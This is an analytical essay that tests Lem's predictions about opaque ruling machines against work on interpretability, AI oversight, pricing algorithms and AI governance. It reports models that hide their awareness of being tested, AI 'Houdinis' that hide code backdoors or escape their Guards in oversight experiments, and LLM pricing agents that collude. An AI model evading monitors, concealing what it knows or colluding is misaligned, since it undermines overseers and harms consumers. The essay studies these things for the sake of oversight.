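Researchers can answer a particular question without most of this detail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into ordinary sentences. One language model writes a description of the activations, and a second tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. The researchers train the two together, so that descriptions become more informative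 as the reconstructions improve. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used the method to find cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward a description for being true, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

Another technique, the *Jacobian lens*, looks for words that a model is ready to use but may never write. For every token in the vocabulary, it identifies the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, averaged over 1,000 prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several uses, including one in which the lens showed that a Claude model had noticed a bug in code it was reading. When these patterns were suppressed, a model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.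 These patterns make up only a small part of a model's internal activity, however, and the lens does not capture most of its internal features.

Two leading interpretability teams no longer make complete understanding their main aim. Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on them (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team used to mainly try to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

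Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. Models have done things their developers did not want, including attacks on real computer systems, and somebody has to find out why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. This trend connects ability with opacity, as Lem did, but only for people who watch from outside, and it gives researchers a stronger reason to look inside.

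### Judging the weak and the strong version

The weak version of Lem's claim is that the builders will not know how their machine works. For today's large models, this is true if knowing means having a complete account, since companies train and release the models without one. It is false if knowing means understanding the principle, because the builders know exactly how the training program works. If knowing means being able to answer specific questions about a model, the claim is partly true, because researchers can now answer some of them but their methods sometimes give misleading results.

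Lem was wrong, at least so far, about why builders would not understand their machines. He thought it would be mainly because they had no need to, but today's builders employ teams to find out how the machines work. His explanation better fits how those teams choose what to study. The teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have decided that they can do useful work without a complete account, and are concentrating on the questions they most need to answer.

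The strong version of the argument, that nobody can know how such a machine works, has good support only if knowing means that one person holds a complete model of it in their head, since nobody will memorise 286,000 neurons for every word. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly counts against the argument in the other senses of knowing. Researchers have explained things in large models that they could not explain in much smaller ones three years earlier, and they have found no point beyond which explanation fails.

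The strong version could still be true. Knowing what each neuron does may not be enough to explain why a model recommended closing a steelworks, just as knowing every word in a contract may not be enough to see what it commits the signer to. The community that understands these networks also includes AI agents, which write the descriptions, and people have read only a small fraction of those descriptions.

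The networks in these studies also had fixed weights. Lem's ruling machine goes on learning, so an explanation of it might be out of date before it was finished. Its builders could study a saved copy, but their findings would apply to the working machine only as far as the relevant parts had stayed the same. They could also pause its learning until they caught up, if the society it regulated didn't need it to keep adapting in the meantime.

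## Can people oversee a machine with more variety than they have?

People can oversee a machine without being able to explain everything it does. They need to notice when its decisions are going wrong and be able to correct or stop them. Some recent work on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, uses Ashby's law of requisite variety to argue that people cannot do even this without help.

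The idea that people cannot control advanced AI is older than the argument that overseers have too little variety. In 2020 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in *On Controllability of AI* that nobody could fully control advanced AI. One of his arguments imagines giving a machine the order "Disobey!" The machine fails to follow the order whether it obeys or disobeys. This shows that no machine can carry out every possible order, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to stop one from cutting off a city's water.

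### An inequality for overseers

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose a way for companies to govern large numbers of AI agents. They argue that the variety of the agents' behaviour multiplies as a company adds agents, gives them more tools and lets them do more on their own, while a person's mental capacity stays the same. Unaided human oversight therefore "fails mathematically, not managerially". For oversight to work, they require that

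V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

G is the amplification people get from summaries, automatic sorting of cases and AI assistants. The inequality has to hold when the agents are busiest, and a company that cannot satisfy it should not deploy the agents.

By this reasoning, a company that gets better at deploying agents makes its own oversight harder. Going from 20 agents to 200 raises the number of pairs in which one agent might affect the other from 190 to 19,900. G therefore has to keep rising as the company adds agents.

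The inequality with G is not Ashby's law, and Telukunta and colleagues do not derive it from the law. They first give a different formula, H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A given O), where O is the overseers' response and A is the agents' behaviour. This formula is always true, because its right-hand side is the amount of information the responses carry about the behaviour, which can never exceed the variety of the responses. It holds even if an overseer is asleep, since the overseer's responses then have no variety and carry no information about the agents, so both sides are zero. The formula therefore cannot show that oversight fails, and the claim that it does depends entirely on the inequality with G.

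Ashby's law sets a minimum on the variety left in the outcomes, and *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), another paper on the cybernetics of AI agents, states it this way. If the overseers have too little variety, more than one outcome will remain possible, which matters only if some of those outcomes are unacceptable. The inequality with G is stricter than the law because it leaves no room for several acceptable outcomes.

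### Measuring the two sides

Telukunta and colleagues give no unit for V, and the minimum G depends heavily on which unit is used. Suppose that ten agents each choose independently among 16 actions, and an overseer has 1,024 possible responses. If variety is measured in bits, the agents have 40 and the overseer has 10, so G must be at least 4. If variety is counted as the number of options, the agents have about a trillion combinations of actions, so G must be at least a billion. The claim that variety multiplies with the number of agents holds only for counts, because doubling the number of independent agents squares the number of combinations but only doubles the bits.

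It is even harder to decide what counts as a different behaviour. An agent that answers customers' emails has one behaviour if all replies count as the same, two if somebody sorts them into harmful and harmless, and an enormous number if every wording counts separately. The same problem arises with the people overseeing it. A clerk who can only approve or reject a reply has 1 bit of variety, but if she can rewrite it, she has as many possible responses as the agent. People have limited time and attention, but that is different from having a limited number of responses.

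Telukunta and colleagues concede that the variety of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate precisely in a working system. They suggest approximating it from records of what the agents do. Such records can show how varied the behaviour has been, but not what the agents might do in new conditions.

They also collected 62 documented failures of AI agents. By their count, weak human supervision was the main cause of 2 and contributed to 43. AI models extracted the details of each case, and fixed rules then assigned each failure to the earliest safeguard that could have stopped it. This is one reason supervision so rarely appears as the main cause. The collection suggests that poor oversight is common when agents fail, but it cannot show that oversight has to fail, because it contains no cases in which an overseer caught the problem in time.

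### Only the behaviour that matters

An overseer does not need a different response to each of a machine's behaviours. For example, an agent that orders supplies for a hospital might choose among 1,000 products, 50 suppliers and 100 quantities. It could then place five million different orders, or about 22 bits of variety. The hospital's essential variables are its stocks and its budget, and most orders threaten neither. If cancelling is an adequate response to the rest, the overseer needs only two responses, to cancel an order or let it through.

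This doesn't break Ashby's law, which applies when different disturbances need different responses. Cancelling has the same outcome whatever the order was, so a stop button can deal with any number of behaviours, provided stopping is safe. If the agent has ordered the wrong type of blood, cancelling the order prevents one problem but may leave the hospital without blood, and somebody has to work out what to order instead. Lem's advisory body had the same problem with its safety brake.

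The overseer also has to know when to press the button. Suppose that 200 agents each take ten actions a minute, or 120,000 an hour together. Someone who spends 12 seconds on each action can check 300 an hour, which is a quarter of one per cent of them. Like the general in Ashby's exercise, this overseer cannot take in enough information. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* points out that regulation can fail for this reason even when the regulator has a good rule and enough power to act.

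This is a better argument that unaided oversight fails, because a company can measure both the number of actions and the time it takes to check one. But it makes the problem partly managerial after all, since four hundred people could check every action, at great expense. They might still miss harm caused by several actions together if each person saw only one.

### Two more cautious uses of the law

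*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) is about harm of that kind. In its example, a firm allows one agent to read confidential information about a deal and another to send messages to the trading desk. The firm breaks the rules only if information from the first agent reaches the desk through the second. An ordinary log shows that one agent read a file and the other sent a message, but not whether the message drew on the file.

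According to Janssen, a record can settle such a question only if it classifies events in legal terms, such as "confidential information", and shows how they are related, for example that one document derives from another. Without this information, more logs would help very little. The overseers in this case may have plenty of time and possible responses, but they lack the fact they need to settle the question.

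Janssen uses Ashby's law only to support a modest point, that a one-time audit cannot be the only oversight of agents that keep producing new behaviour. The report calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". That seems right, since nobody has counted the varieties involved. The point is convincing without a count, because an auditor who visits in January can't stop something an agent does in March.

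In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This doesn't always require control over every part of a system. A shepherd with a dog, for example, can move a flock without directing each sheep. Since no system has enough variety to counter every possible disturbance, they regard control as a matter of degree. On this view, overseers who don't satisfy the inequality have less control, but may still have enough to achieve their goals.

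They also distinguish a system's *intrinsic variety*, which is what it can do, from its *effective variety*, which is what it will do. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but if its owner has limited it to half power to save fuel, the house will still get cold. They hold that Ashby's law concerns effective variety. An official who is allowed to overrule a machine but never does, because of overwork or fear of blame, therefore has 1 bit of intrinsic variety but no effective variety.

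Chin and colleagues draw this distinction for whoever is trying to stay in control, but it is equally useful for the machine being overseen. A machine that could take a million different actions but takes only ten of them in its job gives its overseers far less to deal with than its abilities suggest. But people can often find out what a machine is able to do by checking its permissions, while they can only predict what it will do. A machine that took ten kinds of action last year may take an eleventh when conditions change.

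### Narrowing, sampling and assistants

The most direct way to help overseers is to narrow what the machine may do. If the hospital's agent can order only 100 products from five suppliers in 20 quantities, the number of possible orders falls from five million to 10,000, a reduction of about 9 bits. The hospital can enforce the limit through its ordering system.

Telukunta and colleagues suggest letting the machine's freedom depend on its record. Suppose a company wants at least 99.9 per cent of its agents' 100,000 decisions to be sound, which allows 100 bad ones. As the agents use up that allowance, the company requires human approval for more kinds of action. The method works only if somebody identifies the bad decisions. Unnoticed harm would leave the agents with more freedom than they should have.

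Narrowing a system's options can also make it less useful. Chin and colleagues point out that making one system serve another's goals usually reduces its effective variety. If all five approved suppliers run out of gloves, the hospital's agent can't turn to a sixth. The loss would be much greater for Lem's ruling machine, because restricting it enough to oversee it easily might remove the variety people built it for.

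Sampling reduces the overseers' work without restricting what the machine can do. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 actions has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one harmful action. That is true whether the machine takes a hundred thousand actions or a hundred million, so the work of checking need not grow with the number of agents. Sampling can reveal a recurring fault, but it can't be relied on to prevent a particular harm. If a single action in a million is disastrous, a sample of 3,000 from that million has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. A company can improve on this by checking every action of the most dangerous kinds and sampling the rest, if it knows in advance which kinds are dangerous.

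Other AI systems can do much of the checking. Telukunta and colleagues recommend an arrangement in which software handles routine cases, an AI system investigates unusual ones, and people decide the few that remain. If an AI assistant flagged one in 1,000 of the 120,000 hourly actions, a person would have 120 to read each hour, with 30 seconds for each. The most serious alerts would skip these stages and go directly to a senior executive, an idea from Stafford Beer.

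The person then depends on the assistant's judgement of what to flag. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes how people overseeing automation may trust the machine too readily, which researchers call *automation bias*, or may end up doing everything themselves. Checking a random sample of the actions that the assistant did not flag is a reasonable compromise between rechecking all 120,000 and accepting whatever it reports. Interpretability tools might also help people check the assistant itself. Even so, an assistant weaker than the machine it watches will miss things, and researchers have begun to measure how many.

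### Weaker overseers in four games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to oversee the other, the Houdini. They played many models against one another and gave each model two ratings for every game, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini. They used the Elo system from chess, in which a Guard wins with probability

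p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. The study measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers. It then fitted lines showing how skill in each game rises with general ability, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the Guard's.

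| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one secret enemy by discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much better than the others, but it is still close to chance, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. A weak overseer therefore does poorly by all four estimates. As the gap widens, the estimate for Debate stays close to chance and the other three get worse.

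The games gave more mixed results. In Debate, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Wargames, ability also helped the Guard more than the Houdini. In Mafia, it helped both sides, but helped the villagers more. Backdoor Code was the only game in which ability helped the Houdini more, and even there the strongest Houdinis won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards. The estimate of 10 per cent therefore seems to depend on extending the fitted lines to Houdinis stronger than any in the experiment.

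Backdoor Code also fits the inequality with G poorly. Houdini can hide a harmful change in a program in countless ways, and the Guard only decides whether to flag the program. Weak Guards often won, although the inequality implies that 1 bit of response gives them almost no chance against so much variety. Some of their success was luck, because many Houdinis failed to produce a change that worked. But when the change did work, more capable Houdinis were no better at getting it past the Guard. The outcome depended on whether the Guard could recognise a suspicious program, which is a question of skill more than of variety.

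Engels and colleagues also studied oversight in stages. People use a weak model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, they trust the stronger model and use it to oversee the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Whether adding stages helps depends on the game. If the gap is 400 points and the game favours neither side, one stage succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and two stages of 200 points both succeed only 6 per cent of the time. If the gap is 800 points but the game gives the Guard an advantage worth 600 at each stage, one stage succeeds 24 per cent of the time, and two stages of 400 points both succeed 58 per cent of the time.

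| Number of stages | Points of ability per stage | Chance that every stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% |
| 2 | 400 | 58% |
| 4 | 200 | 68% |
| 8 | 100 | 65% |

Dividing the climb into stages almost triples the chance of success, but with too many stages the small risks add up. People who want to use weak overseers should therefore look for tasks in which checking is much easier than cheating. But the first table's estimates for the four games already assume the best number of stages, so the method can't raise them further.

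A high success rate may not be enough if oversight has to work repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of failing and any failure is permanent, the chance of still having control falls to half after 69 attempts. The same 1 per cent would be much less alarming where people can recover from a failure, as a hospital can from most bad orders.

These experiments used AI overseers, not people, and models from early 2025 or before. The Houdinis were following instructions to cheat, and Engels and colleagues say that the changes they hid in programs were often obvious to humans. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how well people would oversee a machine that ran an economy. But the results do show that a difference in ability matters more in some tasks than in others, so Lem's dilemma about human supervisors is also more serious for some tasks.

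### What European law asks of overseers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include many that employers use to choose between applicants and that banks use to decide who gets credit. Article 14 requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the way people use it.

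Telukunta and colleagues present their inequality as a testable version of Article 14. They write that an organisation that cannot show its calculation of variety cannot demonstrate effective oversight. Article 14 does not require this calculation. Someone can understand a system's limits, and know when to overrule it, without having a response for everything it might do. A bank employee who sees that a credit system has confused two people with the same name can reverse the refusal without knowing how many other mistakes the system could make.

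Janssen makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. If a company's records cannot show whether anyone had the authority and time to step in, they are no evidence that effective oversight was possible in that case. The company might still have met the Act's separate duty to keep logs. Better records alone would not satisfy Article 14, because an overseer with perfect information can still be incompetent or act too late.

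No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. Telukunta and colleagues say that it applies from August 2026, but the EU postponed that date shortly before their paper came out. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 14. The updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

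The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard under the Act is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

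## What opaque regulators have done in parts of society

Programs were setting prices and ranking patients years before European law imposed any duties on the people who oversee them. Their record is a test of Lem's birth-rate example, in which a machine that follows correlations does harm that neither it nor its human advisers detect. Each program acts on only part of a society.

### Pricing programs

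A petrol station that charges more than its neighbour loses customers, which usually keeps prices down. Economists call a price *supracompetitive* if it is higher than such competition would produce. Firms can charge such prices by agreeing not to undercut each other, which is illegal in most rich countries. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs would arrive at them without an agreement.

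In their main simulation, two firms sell similar products, and in every period each firm's program picks one of 15 prices. The program remembers only the two prices from the period before, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation and each possible price it stores an estimate of future profit, which makes a table of 3,375 numbers. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but now and then it tries one at random. After each period it corrects the estimate it has just used:

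new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

In this method, called Q-learning, α sets how quickly the program learns, and 0.95 is the weight on the next period's profit relative to the current period's. The programs start with no information about the market, cannot communicate, and have no instructions to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues scored the programs' profits on a scale from 0 (ordinary competition) to 100 per cent (one company owning both firms). The programs typically reached 70 to 90 per cent. Adding a third firm lowered the average to 64 per cent, and a fourth lowered it to 56.

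The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its own in the next period, and the two then gradually returned to the high price. Suppose each firm earns 10 a period at the high price, 15 when it alone undercuts, and 6 in each of the three periods of punishment that follow. Undercutting gains 5 at once but loses 4 in each of the next three periods, a total loss of about 10.8 when each period counts for 0.95 of the one before, so a program that has learned this keeps its price high.

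In the simulations, learning took about 850,000 periods on average. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years to go through that many, so the results could not show that real customers were paying more.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for the effect in Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. No public list showed which stations used it, so the researchers searched the price records for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly, for example by altering prices more often or responding faster to a rival. Most of these changes came at about the time the software spread.

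A station might buy the software because its profits were already changing, which would confuse cause and effect. To get round this, the researchers used the decisions of brand headquarters, which choose software for many stations and not with one local market in mind. They then compared stations that had no local rival with stations that had one or more. In the 2020 working-paper version, Assad and colleagues gave these figures for profit margins:

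| Market | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| Station with no local rival | None |
| Stations with local rivals | +9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | None |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

A margin of 8 cents a litre would become about 10 cents in a town where both stations adopted the software. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, a station without rivals should have gained too. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. But the researchers could see the prices and not the programs, so they could not check whether punishment kept the margins up, as it did in the simulations. They knew of no direct evidence that any company had behaved anticompetitively.

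A more ordinary explanation is that a software supplier could coordinate the rival firms that use its software, without any program having to learn how to do so. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, discusses the supplier as a hub and the firms as its spokes.

### Language models and the courts

Pricing agents built on language models need far less practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had such agents compete for a few hundred periods, and the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. The instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion. One version added that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, while another reminded it that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first led to much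 higher ones. The researchers studied the agents' written plans and found that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid starting a price war.

In a related experiment, LLM agents chose for each firm how much of several products to sell, and total supply set the prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that the agents divided the market between them, so each firm could behave like a monopolist in its own share.

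These results are hard to address under competition law. American law forbids agreements to restrain trade but not high prices, and programs that arrive at high prices separately have not agreed to anything. The main court cases have been about rivals who use the same software. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, accusing it of pooling their confidential data. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but accepted limits on its use of such data, including a rule that the data must be at least a year old. A federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had not restrained trade merely by licensing the same pricing software.

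Neither case established that machines had learned to collude by themselves. The courts could examine people, contracts and data flows, which are much easier to interpret than 3,375 numbers or a language model's output about the risk of a price war.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American hospitals offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so hospitals have used commercial software to predict who needs them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such algorithm at a large teaching hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They cite industry estimates that hospitals and insurers applied software of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

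The program did not use race. It measured each patient's need by predicted medical costs, which are generally higher for sicker people. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they found it harder to get care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

The hospital automatically considered patients for extra help if they scored in the top 3 per cent. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. If the program had ranked equally sick patients equally, Black patients would have made up 46.5 per cent of those above the threshold instead of 17.7 per cent.

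The program was built to predict costs and did so about equally well for both groups, so someone who tested it on that task would have found nothing wrong. Lem's advisers make a similar mistake when they test the tooth medicine on animals, because their experiment is sound but cannot reveal the harm.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own records of 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and it reduced the bias by 84 per cent. In an October 2019 letter, New York's health and insurance regulators told the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth, to stop using the program unless it could show that the program did not discriminate. A 2024 federal rule required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to look for decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics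 as inputs. That search would have missed this program, which had no such input, but the rule's general ban on discrimination would still have covered it.

### How far the cases bear Lem out

Lem was right about how such harm can happen. Nobody instructed the pricing programs to overcharge drivers, or the hospital's program to place Black patients lower on its list. Each program used whatever patterns in its data helped it meet its target, and its owners had little reason to look further while profits rose and predictions came true. Lem was less accurate about who would be harmed. He feared that a self-regulating steel mill would bankrupt its competitors, but the pricing programs learned not to undercut theirs, and customers paid higher prices as a result.

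Complexity had little to do with these results. At two seconds per number, a person could read a simulated program's whole table in under two hours, and could work out the punishment for a price cut by following the entries that come after it. The hospital program's fault was its choice of target, which can be described in one sentence. Anyone who knew the target, and knew who gets less medical care in the United States, could have suspected the result.

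The two targets were bad in different ways. Cost was a poor substitute for what the hospital wanted, so a better target helped both the hospital and its patients. Profit was exactly what the petrol stations' owners wanted, so understanding the software better would not have given them a reason to change it, and might have given them a reason to keep it.

Unlike Lem's advisers, outsiders also managed to find these harms. They could do so because they were able to compare equally sick patients of different races, and to compare stations that had rivals with stations that did not.

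However, the record is biased because it contains only the harms that somebody discovered. If a program had done something as roundabout as spreading two genes that are harmful only together, there might be no study of it. The cases show that this kind of harm can be discovered, but not how often it is. Language-model agents also resemble Lem's machine more closely than the older programs do. A harmless-looking phrase can change the prices they charge, and Fish and colleagues had to develop new methods to find out why.

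### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella a minister, the nearest thing so far to an official ruling machine. He put it in charge of public procurement, the contracts the state awards to private companies, and promised that tenders would become completely free of corruption.

In practice, Diella had done more modest work since January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website, where it answered questions and helped to issue about 36,600 documents. Rama said Diella would gradually take over decisions on tenders, but the government did not explain how people would check its decisions. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so legally a person still held the office.

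Even with all its promised powers, Diella would not be a regulator of society in Lem's sense. Judging tenders is an individual administrative task, a kind of task Lem was willing to give to machines. People can also check much of this work, since losing bidders have good reason to complain. The machine cannot stop officials from writing a tender's conditions to suit one company, and those who run it may be corrupt themselves. In December 2025 an Albanian court put the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging.

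### Control that passes piece by piece

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that a society could lose control to machines without formally putting any of them in charge. Ordinary incentives could cause this, without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile machine. On the paper's account, economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and artists. If AI can do that work, the institutions need people less, and people lose a source of influence that didn't depend on anyone's goodwill.

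Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. It has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and in work. If AI companies come to pay that 80 per cent instead, the reason becomes much weaker, even if the constitution stays the same. Each step towards this may be sensible for whoever takes it, because a firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that does not, and a ministry that refuses automated advice makes worse decisions than its neighbours.

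Losses in one area also make losses in others harder to resist. People with less economic power have less influence over the laws that might protect that power, and AI-made culture may affect what they want to protect. Eventually, the state might be efficient but leave its citizens no real part in governing it.

Lem had described something similar when he expected local coordinating machines to lead to national ones and finally a planetary one. He thought complexity would force people to take these steps, whereas the argument by Kulveit and colleagues relies on competition and on institutions that no longer need people. Their argument does not require the machines to be opaque, because a government that understood its software perfectly could still stop needing its citizens.

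Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who notice what is happening may organise, strike, pass laws or refuse to use the technology, which would slow or reverse the process. He adds that people respond to their interpretation of a situation as well as to the situation itself. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could set off a conflict before the technology arrives.

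This is a good objection to any forecast that treats the outcome as settled. Kulveit and colleagues don't quite do that, since they call for regulation, international coordination and research to prevent that outcome. Resistance also depends on people noticing, and a driver who pays two cents more for a litre of petrol can't tell that software is the reason. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially comforting either, because he thinks some of the worst disruption may come from the conflict itself.

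Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, offers some evidence that the process is slow. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports an October 2026 lecture in which he criticised a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will inevitably take over the running of institutions. He said people who hold this view would have expected systems as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment and loss of human power than they have. This counts against a fast version of the argument, though a gradual process would look much like this in its early years. Ball added that he could be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by people.

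### The dispute of November 2026

Some people who build AI think handing over decisions to it would be right as well as likely. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligent AI to rule people permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no other and thought it much better than everyone dying.

Two weeks later the question became a public dispute. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. According to unnamed sources, they reasoned that refusing to give AI control becomes irrational or even unethical once it can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. They compared this with self-driving cars, which they said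 people should let drive if statistics show they are safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also spoken up for human agency.

The report on employees' views relies on sources readers cannot check, but its quotations from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are public. In February 2026 he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward, perhaps on principles derived from human values. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

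Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared rule by AI with autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its original report.

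Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for AI companies to build machines that could replace people, and that voters would refuse if asked. Lovely objects to building such machines at all, while the executives are all building AI and disagree about what it should be allowed to decide.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari came closest to Lem's worry in remarks that Castro also quotes. He fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science, because "the systems that control the world are way beyond our understanding". This could happen even if people kept all their current formal powers.

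### Governing a society and completing a task

Amodei calls using AI to govern a society a terrible idea, but he distinguishes this from using AI to complete a particular task. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his examples of such tasks: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He thinks automation is clearly desirable in many of these cases, but not all.

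Lem distinguished between letting machines rule and giving them single tasks in almost the same way as Amodei, and for a similar reason. Amodei puts self-determination above efficiency, and Lem thought a society had to keep deciding its own fate. Lem was stricter than Amodei about difficult social questions, on which he wanted machines only to help researchers.

The pricing and hospital programs show why it is hard to separate completing a task from regulating. A program that sets one station's petrol price is completing a task. If every station in town uses one, the programs together set the town's fuel prices, although nobody gave them that role. The hospital's program had the task of predicting costs, but once the hospital applied a threshold to its scores, the program helped determine which patients got extra care.

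Amodei partly allows for this by also proposing limits on tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei would consider restricting how independently AI builds the next AI systems, and slowing or stopping some uses so that people have time to adapt to losing jobs. According to *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he added that people may want to keep doing some things that AI does better, so that they still understand and control what matters to them.

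Lem never said when a society should stop, so these limits improve on his advice. But most of them concern how fast automation goes. They would not prevent a society from automating one task after another, slowly and with everyone's consent, until the tasks added up to governing it.
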